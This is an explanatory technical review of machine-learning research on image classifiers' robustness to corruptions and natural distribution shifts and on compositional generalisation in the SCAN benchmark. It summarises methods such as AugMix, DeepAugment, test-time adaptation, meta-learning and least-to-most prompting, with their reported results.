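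L is the usual classification loss for the correct label y, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose there are only two classes, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the original image, 0.9 for one altered version and 0.3 for the other. The average probability for "cat" is 0.7, and the penalty is about 0.19. If all three probabilities were 0.9, the penalty would be zero. The classification loss uses only the original image, so the altered versions affect training only through the penalty.

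AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4, its mean flip rate on ImageNet-P from 57.2 to 37.4, and its clean error from 23.9 to 22.4 per cent. Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues also tested the method's parts separately on CIFAR-10-C, using another network whose error was 26.9 per cent under standard training. Random chains of operations alone reduced this to 17.0 per cent. Adding the consistency loss reduced it to 14.7 per cent, adding blending instead reduced it to 13.1, and adding both reduced it to 11.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from the variety of the training images.

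On all of ImageNet-C, models trained with AugMix were slightly less accurate than models trained on learned noise, at 48.3 against 50.4 per cent. When Rusak and colleagues excluded the noise corruptions, the AugMix models were more accurate, at 50.4 against 47.0 per cent.

### DeepAugment

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues introduced DeepAugment, which passes each photograph through a network that outputs an image, and alters that network at random, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their signs. The output usually still shows the same object, but with unusual distortions. They trained a ResNet-50 on the clean photographs and the outputs of two such networks, one for compressing images and one for enlarging them.

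DeepAugment lowered mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 60.4, and combining it with AugMix lowered mCE to 53.6. The two methods partly make up for each other's weaknesses. DeepAugment reduced the corruption error for zoom blur only from 80 to 76, whereas AugMix reduced it to 64. DeepAugment did better on Gaussian noise, with a corruption error of 49 against AugMix's 67.

Neither method uses any of the 15 test corruptions, but DeepAugment may still produce something similar to pixelation, because one of its networks enlarges images and pixelation also involves enlarging an image. Training on outputs from the enlarging network alone reduced the corruption error for pixelation from 77 to 46, while outputs from the compression network reduced it only to 63.

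### Adapting to the test images

Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the values of each feature on a common scale. During training, the layer takes a feature's values across a batch of images, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. After training, it normally uses a mean and variance stored from the training set. Corrupting the images changes the feature values, so the stored mean and variance no longer match them.

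Suppose a feature had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, but has a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 1 on foggy images. With the training statistics, a foggy image with a value of 17 would get a normalised value of (17 − 10)/2 = 3.5, which would be extreme for later layers. With the foggy statistics, it would get (17 − 16)/1 = 1, a typical value.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replaced the stored statistics with new ones from the corrupted images. This requires no labels and leaves the network's weights unchanged. A few images give unreliable estimates, so they combined the old and new figures:

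mean = [N · (training mean) + n · (test mean)] / (N + n)

The variance follows the same formula, where n is the number of test images and N sets the weight of the training statistics, as if they came from N further images. A standard ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 71.4 with one test image at a time, to 65.0 with eight and to 62.2 with all 50,000. Even one image can help because a convolutional network calculates the same feature at many positions in it.

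Adaptation also helped networks that had trained on altered images.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | mCE | mCE after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 62.2 |
| Stylised images | 69.3 | 59.5 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 51.0 |
| Learned noise | 63.4 | 53.6 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 49.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 45.4 |

The standard network's weights stayed the same, so the corrupted images must still have contained much of the information it needed. Schneider and colleagues also found that errors tended to be higher when the new statistics were further from the stored ones, so this distance could give a user a rough warning of poor accuracy without labelled images.

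The method assumes that the images in a batch share the same kind of shift. In the main tests, every batch had one corruption at one severity. When Schneider and colleagues mixed corruptions and severities, adaptation reduced ResNet-50's error only from 61.1 to 60.9 per cent. ImageNet's test set also has equal numbers of images from every class. A camera that mostly records one kind of object could produce unusual statistics even when its images are uncorrupted, and adapting to those statistics might make predictions worse.

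Schneider and colleagues argue that when many images share the same corruption, ImageNet-C's usual procedure understates how robust a network could be, because the network must process each image as if the corruption were new. A hospital scanner or a camera on a production line may produce thousands of images with the same fault, and a self-driving car may spend an hour in the same storm. They therefore suggest reporting two further scores, one after adapting the network to eight images and one after adapting it to the full set. Neither score is comparable with an ordinary mCE, because the network has had more information.

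Adaptation did not help every network. For a large ResNeXt-101 pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, it lowered the mCE only from 51.7 to 51.6, and for an even larger version it raised the error from 45.7 to 47.3. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the pretraining had already removed much of the difference in statistics between clean and corrupted images.

The vision-transformer versions of CLIP, which was trained on images and captions, use layer normalisation. This calculates the mean and variance afresh for each part of each input, so there are no stored training statistics to replace. One alternative is to adjust some of the network's parameters to make its predictions on the test images more confident, but this can also increase its confidence in wrong answers.

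### Similarity between training and test

Networks trained with AugMix handle motion blur particularly well, although AugMix includes no blur operation. One explanation, from *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, is that blending shifted copies of an image looks much like blurring it. They trained networks with AugMix's blending but only one type of operation at a time. Networks trained on geometric operations, such as shifts, did much better on motion blur than a network trained on clean images, but those trained on colour changes did not.

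To measure such similarities, Mintun and colleagues used a network trained without any of the augmentations they were studying. Let h(x) be the values in its last hidden layer for image x. They describe an alteration t by how much it changes these values on average over a set of images:

f(t) = average of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average position to the nearest of a large sample of the method's alterations:

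minimal sample distance = smallest value of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖ over the sampled alterations a

They use the nearest alteration instead of the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. When a network was trained on images with either impulse noise or motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. A varied method can therefore help with many corruptions even if only a small share of its images resembles each one.

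Mintun and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 combinations of nine basic image augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between the augmentations' distance from the corruption and the network's error on it was above 0.6, reaching 0.90 for impulse noise. The correlation was weak for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression, ranging from 0.27 to 0.35.

If similarity explains much of the improvement, methods that do well on ImageNet-C should do worse on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to check this. They started with 30 new corruptions and sampled 100,000 sets of ten, keeping the average difficulty for a standard network within one percentage point of ImageNet-C's. They chose the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance from ImageNet-C. These include checkerboard patterns that cover parts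 of the image, bright sparkles, and distortions like those of light passing through water. Mintun and colleagues fixed the selection procedure before looking at how the augmentation methods performed.

The next table gives average errors for ResNet-50, not divided by AlexNet's. The last column compares each method's improvement over the standard network on the two benchmarks. Patch Gaussian adds noise to a random square of the image, and AutoAugment uses operations that a search algorithm chose for accuracy on clean images.

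| Training | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-C-bar error (%) | Share of the improvement that remains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65 |
| Stylised images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60 |
| Learned noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55 |

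Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian lost almost all of its improvement, while AugMix kept more than half. Methods that used more varied images generally kept more of their improvement.

The averages still hide large differences between corruptions. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced the error on single-frequency noise from 79.0 to 48.0 per cent, but on one kind of sparkle only from 76.7 to 74.3. When Mintun and colleagues recalculated the averages without two of the ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had errors of 57.3 and 57.2 per cent, barely below the standard network's 57.4.

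Five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation, including a vision transformer, showed no consistent loss on ImageNet-C-bar, so it is not simply a harder test than ImageNet-C. Three had lower errors on it, one had almost the same error and one did slightly worse. However, the distance measure has faults. It placed one kind of noise far from ImageNet-C, although that noise resembles impulse noise and every augmentation method beat standard training on it. The measure also does not easily explain why stylised training lost two thirds of its advantage, since stylised images look unlike the corruptions in either test.

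### Gains on held-out corruptions

Some improvements extend to corruptions that a network has not trained on. Rusak and colleagues' 5-point gain outside the noise types is one example, though similarity between training and test corruptions may account for part of that gain too. Mintun and colleagues found that glass blur, which rearranges pixels at random, behaved more like noise than like blur for the methods they compared. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested a ResNet-50 trained on speckle noise, which is not among the 15 test corruptions. Its corruption error fell from 82 to 47 on shot noise and from 89 to 83 on glass blur, but stayed at 80 on zoom blur and 66 on fog.

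Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, tested whether one network could pass on its robustness to another that never saw a corrupted image. They trained a "teacher" on small images with all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. They then fine-tuned a "student" on clean images from a different and harder dataset, with an objective that combined two aims:

loss = α · (classification loss) + (1 − α) · (1 − CKA)

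CKA, or centred kernel alignment, is high when images that are similar in the teacher's representation are also similar in the student's. The objective therefore trains the student to organise images as the teacher does, even though the two networks have different classes. The number α sets the balance between matching the teacher in this way and classifying the images correctly.

Pogoncheff and Beyeler tested the students on ImageNet-C's four development corruptions, which neither the teacher nor the students had been trained on. With a CIFAR-10 teacher and a CIFAR-100 student, accuracy over clean and corrupted images rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points across three architectures. For ResNet-18, it rose from 52.0 to 57.4 per cent. On average, the gains across the three architectures closed about a third of the gap to students trained directly on corrupted images, twice as much as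 the next best method.

The result shows that robustness can pass between networks through the structure of their representations. It is weaker evidence of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions, because the teacher had trained on three kinds of noise and four of blur, and the development corruptions include another of each. Mintun and colleagues consider the whole development set too similar to the main 15 corruptions to test generalisation. Testing BIRD's students on ImageNet-C-bar's corruptions would be more informative.

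### What a lower mCE can mean

Very different networks can have almost the same mCE. The ResNeXt-101 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests scored 62.2 after training only on clean photographs, a ResNet-50 trained on learned noise scored 63.4, and a standard ResNet-50 scored 62.2 after adapting to the test images.

The ResNeXt-101 is the best candidate for a more general representation, because it had no experience of the corruptions from its training images or the test procedure. More of the noise-trained network's advantage comes from training data that resemble the test, and that advantage shrank by more than half on ImageNet-C-bar. The adapted network has an advantage only while the same corruption persists, so it could work well for a fixed inspection camera with a dirty lens but poorly for sorting photographs from thousands of different phones.

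## Methods that raise SCAN scores

In 2018, Lake and Baroni's best overall network got 0.1 per cent of commands right on the "jump" split and 13.8 per cent on the length split. Several later methods score above 99 per cent on one or both. Each supplies something the original training lacked, such as rules for breaking commands into parts, more varied examples, practice on similar languages or a worked procedure. A high score is weaker evidence of a network's ability to generalise when the method supplies more of the solution.

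### Built-in grammar

One approach combines a neural network with a conventional program that handles symbols. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) review such systems in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*. One of them, the neural-symbolic stack machine of Chen and colleagues (2020), scores 100 per cent on SCAN, including the length split. Its network reads a command and chooses a series of operations, which the program carries out. These operations let the system split a command into parts, translate each part separately and join the results. The network has to learn when to use each operation, but the designers supply the operations themselves, which already work on phrases of any length.

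Gordon and colleagues (2020) built in less knowledge. Their network treats certain words as interchangeable, so that swapping "jump" and "walk" in the command swaps JUMP and WALK in the answer. The "jump" split tests this knowledge. It doesn't help with longer commands, and Zhou and colleagues report that networks of this kind, without symbolic parts, still fail on them.

A more recent system makes it easier to see how much the grammar contributes. Noviello, Beger and colleagues (2025) introduced MIRAGE in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization*. It consists of a small transformer that simplifies a command one step at a time and a program that keeps track of the results. The transformer receives the rules of the grammar along with the command, and each rule has a priority, like the order of operations in arithmetic. In simplified form, MIRAGE handles "jump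 left twice after walk" as follows:

1. The transformer picks out "jump left", which has the highest priority. The program replaces it with a placeholder, A, leaving "A twice after walk".
2. The transformer picks out "A twice", and the program replaces it with B, leaving "B after walk".
3. The transformer picks out the last pattern, and the program puts the actions for "walk" before those for B.
4. The program replaces the placeholders with what they stand for, which gives WALK LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.

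MIRAGE's transformer never trains on SCAN. It trains on single steps in randomly generated grammars, using commands with at most two levels of structure. MIRAGE scores 99.4 per cent on the length split and 99.7 per cent on the "jump" split, compared with 13.6 and 0.4 per cent for an ordinary transformer trained on each split.

These scores require a complete and correct grammar. When Noviello and colleagues shifted the rules' argument positions by one or two words, accuracy on the full dataset fell from 99.6 to 0.065 per cent. Removing the priorities instead lowered it to 71.9 per cent. They also wrote two programs that extract rules from example commands, but those programs then do much of the generalising.

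The rules alone are not enough, however. When Noviello and colleagues also added them to the input of the ordinary transformer, it got 15.9 per cent on the length split and 0.03 per cent on "jump". Unlike MIRAGE's transformer, it had not practised applying rules one step at a time.

### Templates and recombined examples

Another method changes the data instead of the network. In *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025) use a program to find recurring patterns in the training commands, such as "_ opposite _ twice", where the gaps can hold different words. The program replaces those words with numbered slots in both the command and the answer, so the network receives the same input for "jump opposite right twice" and "walk opposite left twice". After the network answers, the program puts the original words back.

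This method raised an ordinary transformer's accuracy to 47.8 per cent on "jump" and 20.7 per cent on "around right". The program uses one-word commands as a dictionary that maps "jump" to JUMP. Replacing a word with a slot can also hide information that matters. "Turn around right" and "walk around right" look the same once a slot replaces the first word, but they need different kinds of answer.

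Data augmentation for SCAN usually makes new training commands from parts of old ones. According to Moisio and colleagues, Andreas's 2020 method finds fragments that occur in the same surroundings and treats them as members of the same category. "Jump" and "walk" both occur as complete commands, for instance, so the method could turn "walk twice" into "jump twice", with the answer JUMP JUMP.

Moisio and colleagues point out that augmentation can succeed by recreating the test commands, so the network no longer has to generalise. If "jump twice" is in the training set, the augmentation program has already done the generalising that the "jump" split was supposed to test. Such methods can still be useful to someone who only needs a working system. According to Zhou and colleagues, these methods do not solve the length split, which makes sense because swapping one verb for another doesn't change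 the length of the answer.

### More verbs and more structures

Patel and colleagues (2022) also added training data but kept "jump" out of every longer command. They invented new verbs that behave like "walk", "look" and "run", and included them in all kinds of commands. With enough of these verbs, ordinary transformers scored close to 100 per cent on the longer "jump" commands.

A simple calculation suggests why this might work. If a learner starts by treating every possible rate of irregular verbs as equally likely, then after it sees n verbs that all follow the rule, the probability that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is 80 per cent after the three ordinary verbs in SCAN, but 98.9 per cent after 93 verbs. A network does not necessarily make this calculation, but having more regular verbs also makes it less efficient to learn each one separately.

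Moisio and colleagues extended the idea from words to phrase structures. They define the *type diversity* of a category as the number of constructors it has, where a constructor is a grammar rule that builds members of that category. Each verb is one constructor of the category "verb". "Run left", "run opposite left" and "run around left" come from three different constructors of verb phrases. "Walk opposite left" doesn't add to the diversity of verb phrases, because it has the same structure as "run opposite left" with a different verb.

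The experiments covered three categories. In each, one constructor appeared in the training data only in a single simple command, and varying numbers of invented constructors were added.

| Category | What the network had to generalise | Constructors added |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | "jump" | 0, 10, 30, 60 or 90 |
| Verb phrase | "opposite" | 0, 1, 10, 30, 60 or 90 |
| Group of three verb phrases | An invented word for carrying out the second phrase, then the third, then the first | 0, 4, 8 or 16 |

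One invented verb phrase, "walk avaa left", means turning left, walking and then turning left twice more. Combining all the options gave 120 training sets, and Moisio and colleagues trained 14 transformers on each. They kept the sets about the same size, except for the one with no additions, so that the amount of data would not explain the results.

For all three categories, accuracy was about 0 to 3 per cent when the category had little diversity and rose to between 60 and 90 per cent when it had much more. Earlier studies had found that transformers generalise more easily to new uses of words than to new uses of structures. Moisio and colleagues attribute that difference to the datasets, which contained many words but few structures.

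Diversity in one category could also raise or lower accuracy in another. Adding 90 verb-phrase structures raised average accuracy on "jump" from 3 to 14 per cent when there were only 10 extra verbs, but lowered it from 93 to 76 per cent when there were 90 extra verbs. Accuracy probably fell because more constructors in a dataset of fixed size leave fewer examples of each.

These experiments show that a standard transformer can learn to generalise without seeing the test commands or having a grammar built in. The evidence is somewhat weaker for structures than for words. Every structure in the SCAN variants has its own marker, such as "opposite" or "avaa", so learning a structure is rather like learning a word. Many structures in natural languages have no single word that identifies them.

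### Practice on many small languages

Lake and Baroni took a different approach in 2023, training a network to learn new languages from a few examples. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. They used a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters and trained it on 100,000 short tasks, called episodes. For the invented language of coloured circles that they also gave to people, training worked like this:

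1. A program generates a random grammar. Four words each stand for one colour, and three are functions, which might repeat or rearrange the colours around them.
2. The program uses the grammar to produce 14 study examples, with answers, and 10 new instructions.
3. The transformer receives the study examples together with one new instruction and produces an answer. It never sees the grammar.
4. The training procedure compares this answer with a target and adjusts the network's parameters.
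5. The next episode has a different grammar, so the same word may now have another meaning.

Word meanings keep changing here, so memorising them is useless, and the network does better by learning to work them out from the study examples and combine them. During testing, its parameters stay fixed and it gets a new grammar.

Lake and Baroni compared the network with 25 people who had the same 14 study examples. The best of ten trained networks got every instruction right when it always gave its most likely answer. When the researchers instead sampled answers according to the network's probabilities, it gave the rule-based answer 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for people. On answers longer than any in the study examples, the network scored 77.8 per cent and people scored 72.5 per cent.

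Some of this similarity came directly from the training, because Lake and Baroni had mixed human-like mistakes into the target answers at about the rates they had observed in people. Even so, giving each word exactly one circle accounted for 56.3 per cent of the network's errors but only 24.4 per cent of people's. A symbolic model that had the grammar built in and made the same kinds of mistake predicted the participants' answers about as well as the network did. Lake and Baroni say that they are modelling adults' skills, not how adults acquire them, and that children do not learn from thousands of artificial grammars.

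The SCAN episodes exchange the meanings of words, so "walk" might mean JUMP in one episode and LOOK in another. The table gives the percentage of commands each network got right.

| Split | Ordinary transformer | Transformer with meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100.00 | 99.98 |
| "Jump" | 0.73 | 99.78 |
| "Around right" | 48.87 | 99.96 |
| "Opposite right" | 0.00 | 99.94 |

The network with meta-learning got nothing right on the length split. Exchanging meanings gives it practice with words in new roles but not with longer answers. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning works when the test episode is similar to the practice episodes, even if the instruction is new. For example, "jump twice" may be missing from the study examples, but the network has often practised using a word in a longer command after seeing it only on its own. Meta-learning therefore changes what counts as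 a shift, since the network has already practised the kind of task that a new command belongs to.

### Objections to the meta-learning result

Lake and Baroni presented their network as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*. They examined Lake and Baroni's 200 validation grammars and found that 179 used a combination of functions that had already occurred in training, apart from the specific words and colours. The network might have memorised those combinations and only had to work out which word went with which function.

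They then ran Lake and Baroni's best network ten times on every instruction. On the three worst episodes, it got 41, 52 and 54 per cent right. In the worst episode, it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice". The study examples included several simple uses of "thrice" but only one of "twice", in which a colour followed by "thrice twice" produced six circles. Since "thrice" gives three circles, "twice" must double them, because tripling them would have produced nine.

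In another episode, the network grouped the words differently in instructions with very similar structures. Woydt and colleagues consider such inconsistency worse than consistently applying a wrong rule. A person who thinks "twice" means "thrice" will make predictable mistakes, and someone can correct the misunderstanding.

These examples do not show how well the network usually performs. The confusion of "twice" with "thrice" comes from the worst episode in a large set, and Woydt and colleagues wrote the instructions for the other example themselves. People did not see the same grammars, and might also have struggled with a word that had only one complicated example. But a claim of systematicity covers whole families of instructions, so a few clear inconsistencies matter more than they would for an ordinary accuracy score.

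Lake and Baroni's 2023 article already accepts part of the criticism, acknowledging that the network does not automatically handle kinds of generalisation it was not trained on and that it had not been tested on the full complexity of natural language. Other researchers have found the approach useful beyond instruction languages. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network trained by meta-learning handled new combinations of colours and animals. Like people, it did better when similar examples came in blocks than when they were mixed. This result extends the comparison with people but does not answer the objection about inconsistent errors.

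Woydt and colleagues blame these errors partly on the network having to answer in a single pass. They argue that a learner should be able to form a rule, check it against the examples and revise it. Lake and Baroni's network has no separate step for this.

### Least-to-most prompting

Large language models can work through a problem in several steps, and Zhou and colleagues used this to solve SCAN without further training. Their method, least-to-most prompting, gives the model examples of how to break a command into smaller commands and how to translate those into actions. A prompt is the text that a language model receives as input. For "look around right thrice and walk twice", a command also used in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), the procedure is:

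1. The model receives eight examples of breaking up commands. It then divides this one into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice".
2. The model receives 14 examples of translation, followed by "look right". It answers RTURN + LOOK.
3. A program adds that answer to the prompt and gives the model "look around right". It answers (RTURN + LOOK) × 4.
4. With both answers in the prompt, the model translates "look around right thrice" as (RTURN + LOOK) × 4 × 3.
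5. It translates "walk twice" as WALK × 2.
6. The model receives the whole command and joins the two parts, giving (RTURN + LOOK) × 4 × 3 + WALK × 2. A program then writes this out as 26 actions.

Zhou and colleagues compared this with two other prompting methods. Standard prompting gives the model 14 translations without explanations. Chain-of-thought prompting adds the reasoning behind each translation but does not break up the new command first. The table gives accuracy on the length split for three OpenAI models. The figures for text-davinci-002 come from only 100 commands.

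| Prompting method | code-davinci-001 (%) | text-davinci-002 (%) | code-davinci-002 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.4 | 6.0 | 16.7 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 |
| Least-to-most | 60.7 | 76.0 | 99.7 |

The best model made 13 errors on the 3,920 test commands. In six, it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" after "around", for example by repeating a phrase nine times instead of twelve. In the other seven, it treated "after" as "and". Accuracy was about the same on the other splits.

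Zhou and colleagues contrast their 14 examples with the more than 15,000 that specialised systems train on. But they chose the 14 to cover all of SCAN's rules, and they used eight more to show how to break up commands. One of those eight is "look around right thrice and walk". The training set for the length split has no phrases like "look around right thrice", and *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) identifies this gap as a major source of the split's difficulty. The prompt shows the model how to break up such a phrase, so the model does not have to infer it.

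The notation also makes the task easier, because the model can write "× 4 × 3" instead of producing 24 actions in the right order without losing count. In a separate test, though, the model expanded such formulas into actions with 99.7 per cent accuracy when given a few examples, so the notation is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) treats the prompting result as evidence that compositional ability can emerge in a model trained mainly to predict the next word. The result partly supports this view. The model broke up and translated thousands of commands after seeing 22 examples, and weaker models did worse with the same prompts, so success depended on the model as well as the prompts. But people designed the procedure around SCAN's grammar, which has only 20 rules according to *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*. Zhou and colleagues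 attribute their exceptional results to how easy SCAN commands are to break up. They found that prompts for breaking up one kind of problem usually do not work well on another.

SCAN may also have been in the model's pretraining data, since the dataset had been public for several years. Memorised answers would not explain the results well, because the same model got only 16.7 per cent right with standard prompting, but earlier exposure could still have made the rules easier to recognise. All three models are old by 2026 standards, so their low scores with standard prompting do not establish a limit for current models.

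### Fine-tuning on short commands

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned two open language models on SCAN's training sets. They first used supervised training, which teaches a model to predict each successive piece of the correct answer, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards complete answers.

For each training command, the model produces eight answers. A program gives each one a reward, r, and calculates how much better or worse it is than the rest of the group:

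advantage = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose two of the eight answers are right and receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

Fu and Liu also tried a reward that gives partial credit. One part measures how many of the required kinds of action appear in the answer. The other compares the answer's pattern of repetition with that of the right answer, whatever the actions are. If the right answer is JUMP JUMP LTURN, the answer WALK WALK LTURN gets half credit for its actions and full credit for its pattern.

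| Model and training | Length split (%) | "Turn left" split (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 11.88 | 69.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward for correct answers only | 18.49 | 71.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, partial credit | 23.44 | 70.74 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, supervised | 18.41 | 78.06 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, reward for correct answers only | 22.68 | 79.13 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, partial credit | 21.81 | 78.76 |

Reinforcement learning almost doubled Llama's score on the length split, but only to slightly above the 20.8 per cent that a small recurrent network reached in 2018. On the "turn left" split, both language models scored below the 90 per cent that a 2018 network reached. Pretraining on large amounts of text evidently did not remove the difficulty of these splits.

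Most of the wrong answers were partly right. Llama's answers on the length split contained 98 per cent of the required kinds of action and matched the pattern of repetition at 92 per cent of positions. An answer counts as correct on SCAN only if every action is right, and these answers have at least 24 actions, so errors at a small share of positions are enough to make most of them wrong.

Fu and Liu also counted how often at least one of several sampled answers was right. With one answer per command, supervised training scored 11.0 per cent on the length split and reinforcement learning with partial credit scored 23.9 per cent. With ten answers, the scores were 23.8 and 24.4 per cent. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce occasionally.

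The ceiling of about 24 per cent may be related to the missing "around … thrice" phrases. A model that got every test command containing such a phrase wrong and all the others right would score 19.8 per cent. Fu and Liu do not report accuracy separately for these commands, so this is only a possible explanation. They did find that accuracy was highest on the shortest test answers, which have 24 to 26 actions.

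### Why the prompting and fine-tuning scores differ

Scores of 99.7 and 23.44 per cent on the same test commands are compatible because the models had different information and produced their answers differently. The fine-tuned models trained on 16,990 commands, none of which combined a verb with "around" and "thrice", and had to write each long answer in one go. The prompted model had far fewer examples, but they covered every rule, and it could solve a long command by first solving shorter ones.

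Breaking up the command seems to be the more important of these two differences. Chain-of-thought prompting used the same 14 explained translations as least-to-most prompting but scored only 16.2 per cent. The ordinary transformer in Noviello and colleagues' experiment gained little from being given SCAN's rules in its input, whereas MIRAGE succeeded by applying them one at a time. The comparison between the two prompting methods isn't perfect, because the examples of breaking up commands also give some information about the missing phrases.

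Training on worked steps is another way to separate the two differences. *Position as Probability* (Lee, 2025) keeps the original length split but rewrites the answers to include intermediate steps. The answer to "walk around left thrice", for instance, first repeats "walk around left" three times and then translates each copy into actions. A network can learn the first step from shorter phrases with "thrice" and the second from commands with "around left", so it never has to produce the actions for the unfamiliar phrase all at once.

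Lee trained a transformer with a new way of tracking positions in a sequence, and reports near-perfect accuracy even on the longest test answers. A network can therefore do well on the length split without seeing the missing phrases, if its training answers show how to break commands up. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Lee measured test accuracy repeatedly during training and averaged the three best results, which tends to overstate the finished network's accuracy. The new way of tracking positions may also account for part of the gain.

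## Whether corruption robustness carries over to natural shifts

AugMix and DeepAugment, which train networks on altered photographs, greatly reduce errors on ImageNet-C, where a program made every image. A natural shift, by contrast, is a difference between sets of unaltered data, such as photographs from a new camera or tissue samples from another hospital, and nobody can list exactly what has changed. If robustness to corruptions carried over to natural shifts, developers could rely on ImageNet-C instead of collecting new data for every place where they plan to use a model. Whether it carries over depends partly on how they measure robustness.

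### Effective and relative robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues explain the difficulty in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* with two hypothetical classifiers. The first gets 80 per cent of ordinary test images right and 75 per cent after a shift. The second falls from 90 per cent to 76. The second is more accurate after the shift, but it loses 14 percentage points where the first loses 5. Its one-point lead may come only from its higher accuracy on ordinary images.

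To separate the two, Taori and colleagues compare each model with what is normal for a model of its accuracy. Let acc₁ be accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted one. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where β(x) is the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with a standard accuracy of x. They estimate β from standard models only, meaning models trained on the usual ImageNet training set without any special method for robustness. They convert each accuracy a to its log-odds, logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)), and fit a straight line:

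logit(β(x)) = m · logit(x) + k

The logit scale stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent, so an improvement from 90 to 95 per cent is larger on that scale than one from 50 to 55 per cent.

Suppose that m = 1 and k = −ln 2, so the shift halves a standard model's odds of being right. An accuracy of 80 per cent is odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1, or 66.7 per cent. An accuracy of 90 per cent is odds of 9 to 1, which become 4.5 to 1, or 81.8 per cent. The first classifier has an effective robustness of 75 − 66.7 = 8.3 points, and the second has 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points. ImageNet-C's relative mCE makes a cruder correction, since it treats two models as equally robust if their errors rise by the same amount. On this line, a standard model would lose 13.3 points at 80 per cent accuracy but 8.2 at 90 per cent.

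A method can raise effective robustness while making a model worse. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case. If a standard model on the illustrative line has 90 per cent standard accuracy and 81.8 per cent accuracy under shift, replacing a random half of its answers with guesses among 1,000 classes lowers these to about 45 and 41 per cent. The line predicts only 29 per cent accuracy under shift for a model with 45 per cent standard accuracy, so the change produces an effective robustness of 12 points.

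Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, which compares the model after the change, f′, with the original:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

In the guessing example, τ is −41 points. A useful method should make both numbers positive.

### A test of 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 that used a method meant to improve robustness and 30 trained on much more data. The researchers then asked whether, among the non-standard models, effective robustness to synthetic shifts predicted effective robustness to natural ones. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none.

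| Natural test | What it contains | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in a variety of scenes | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Single video frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust | Single video frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
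| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst frame | The frame, among close neighbours, on which the model does worst | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst frame | The same, from other videos | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified | 0.02 | −0.12 |

A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For example, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix averaged 58.3 per cent accuracy on corrupted images, almost 17 points more than an ordinary ResNet-50 (41.6 per cent). On the new photographs in ImageNetV2, its effective robustness was only 0.7 points higher (−0.1 compared with −0.8).

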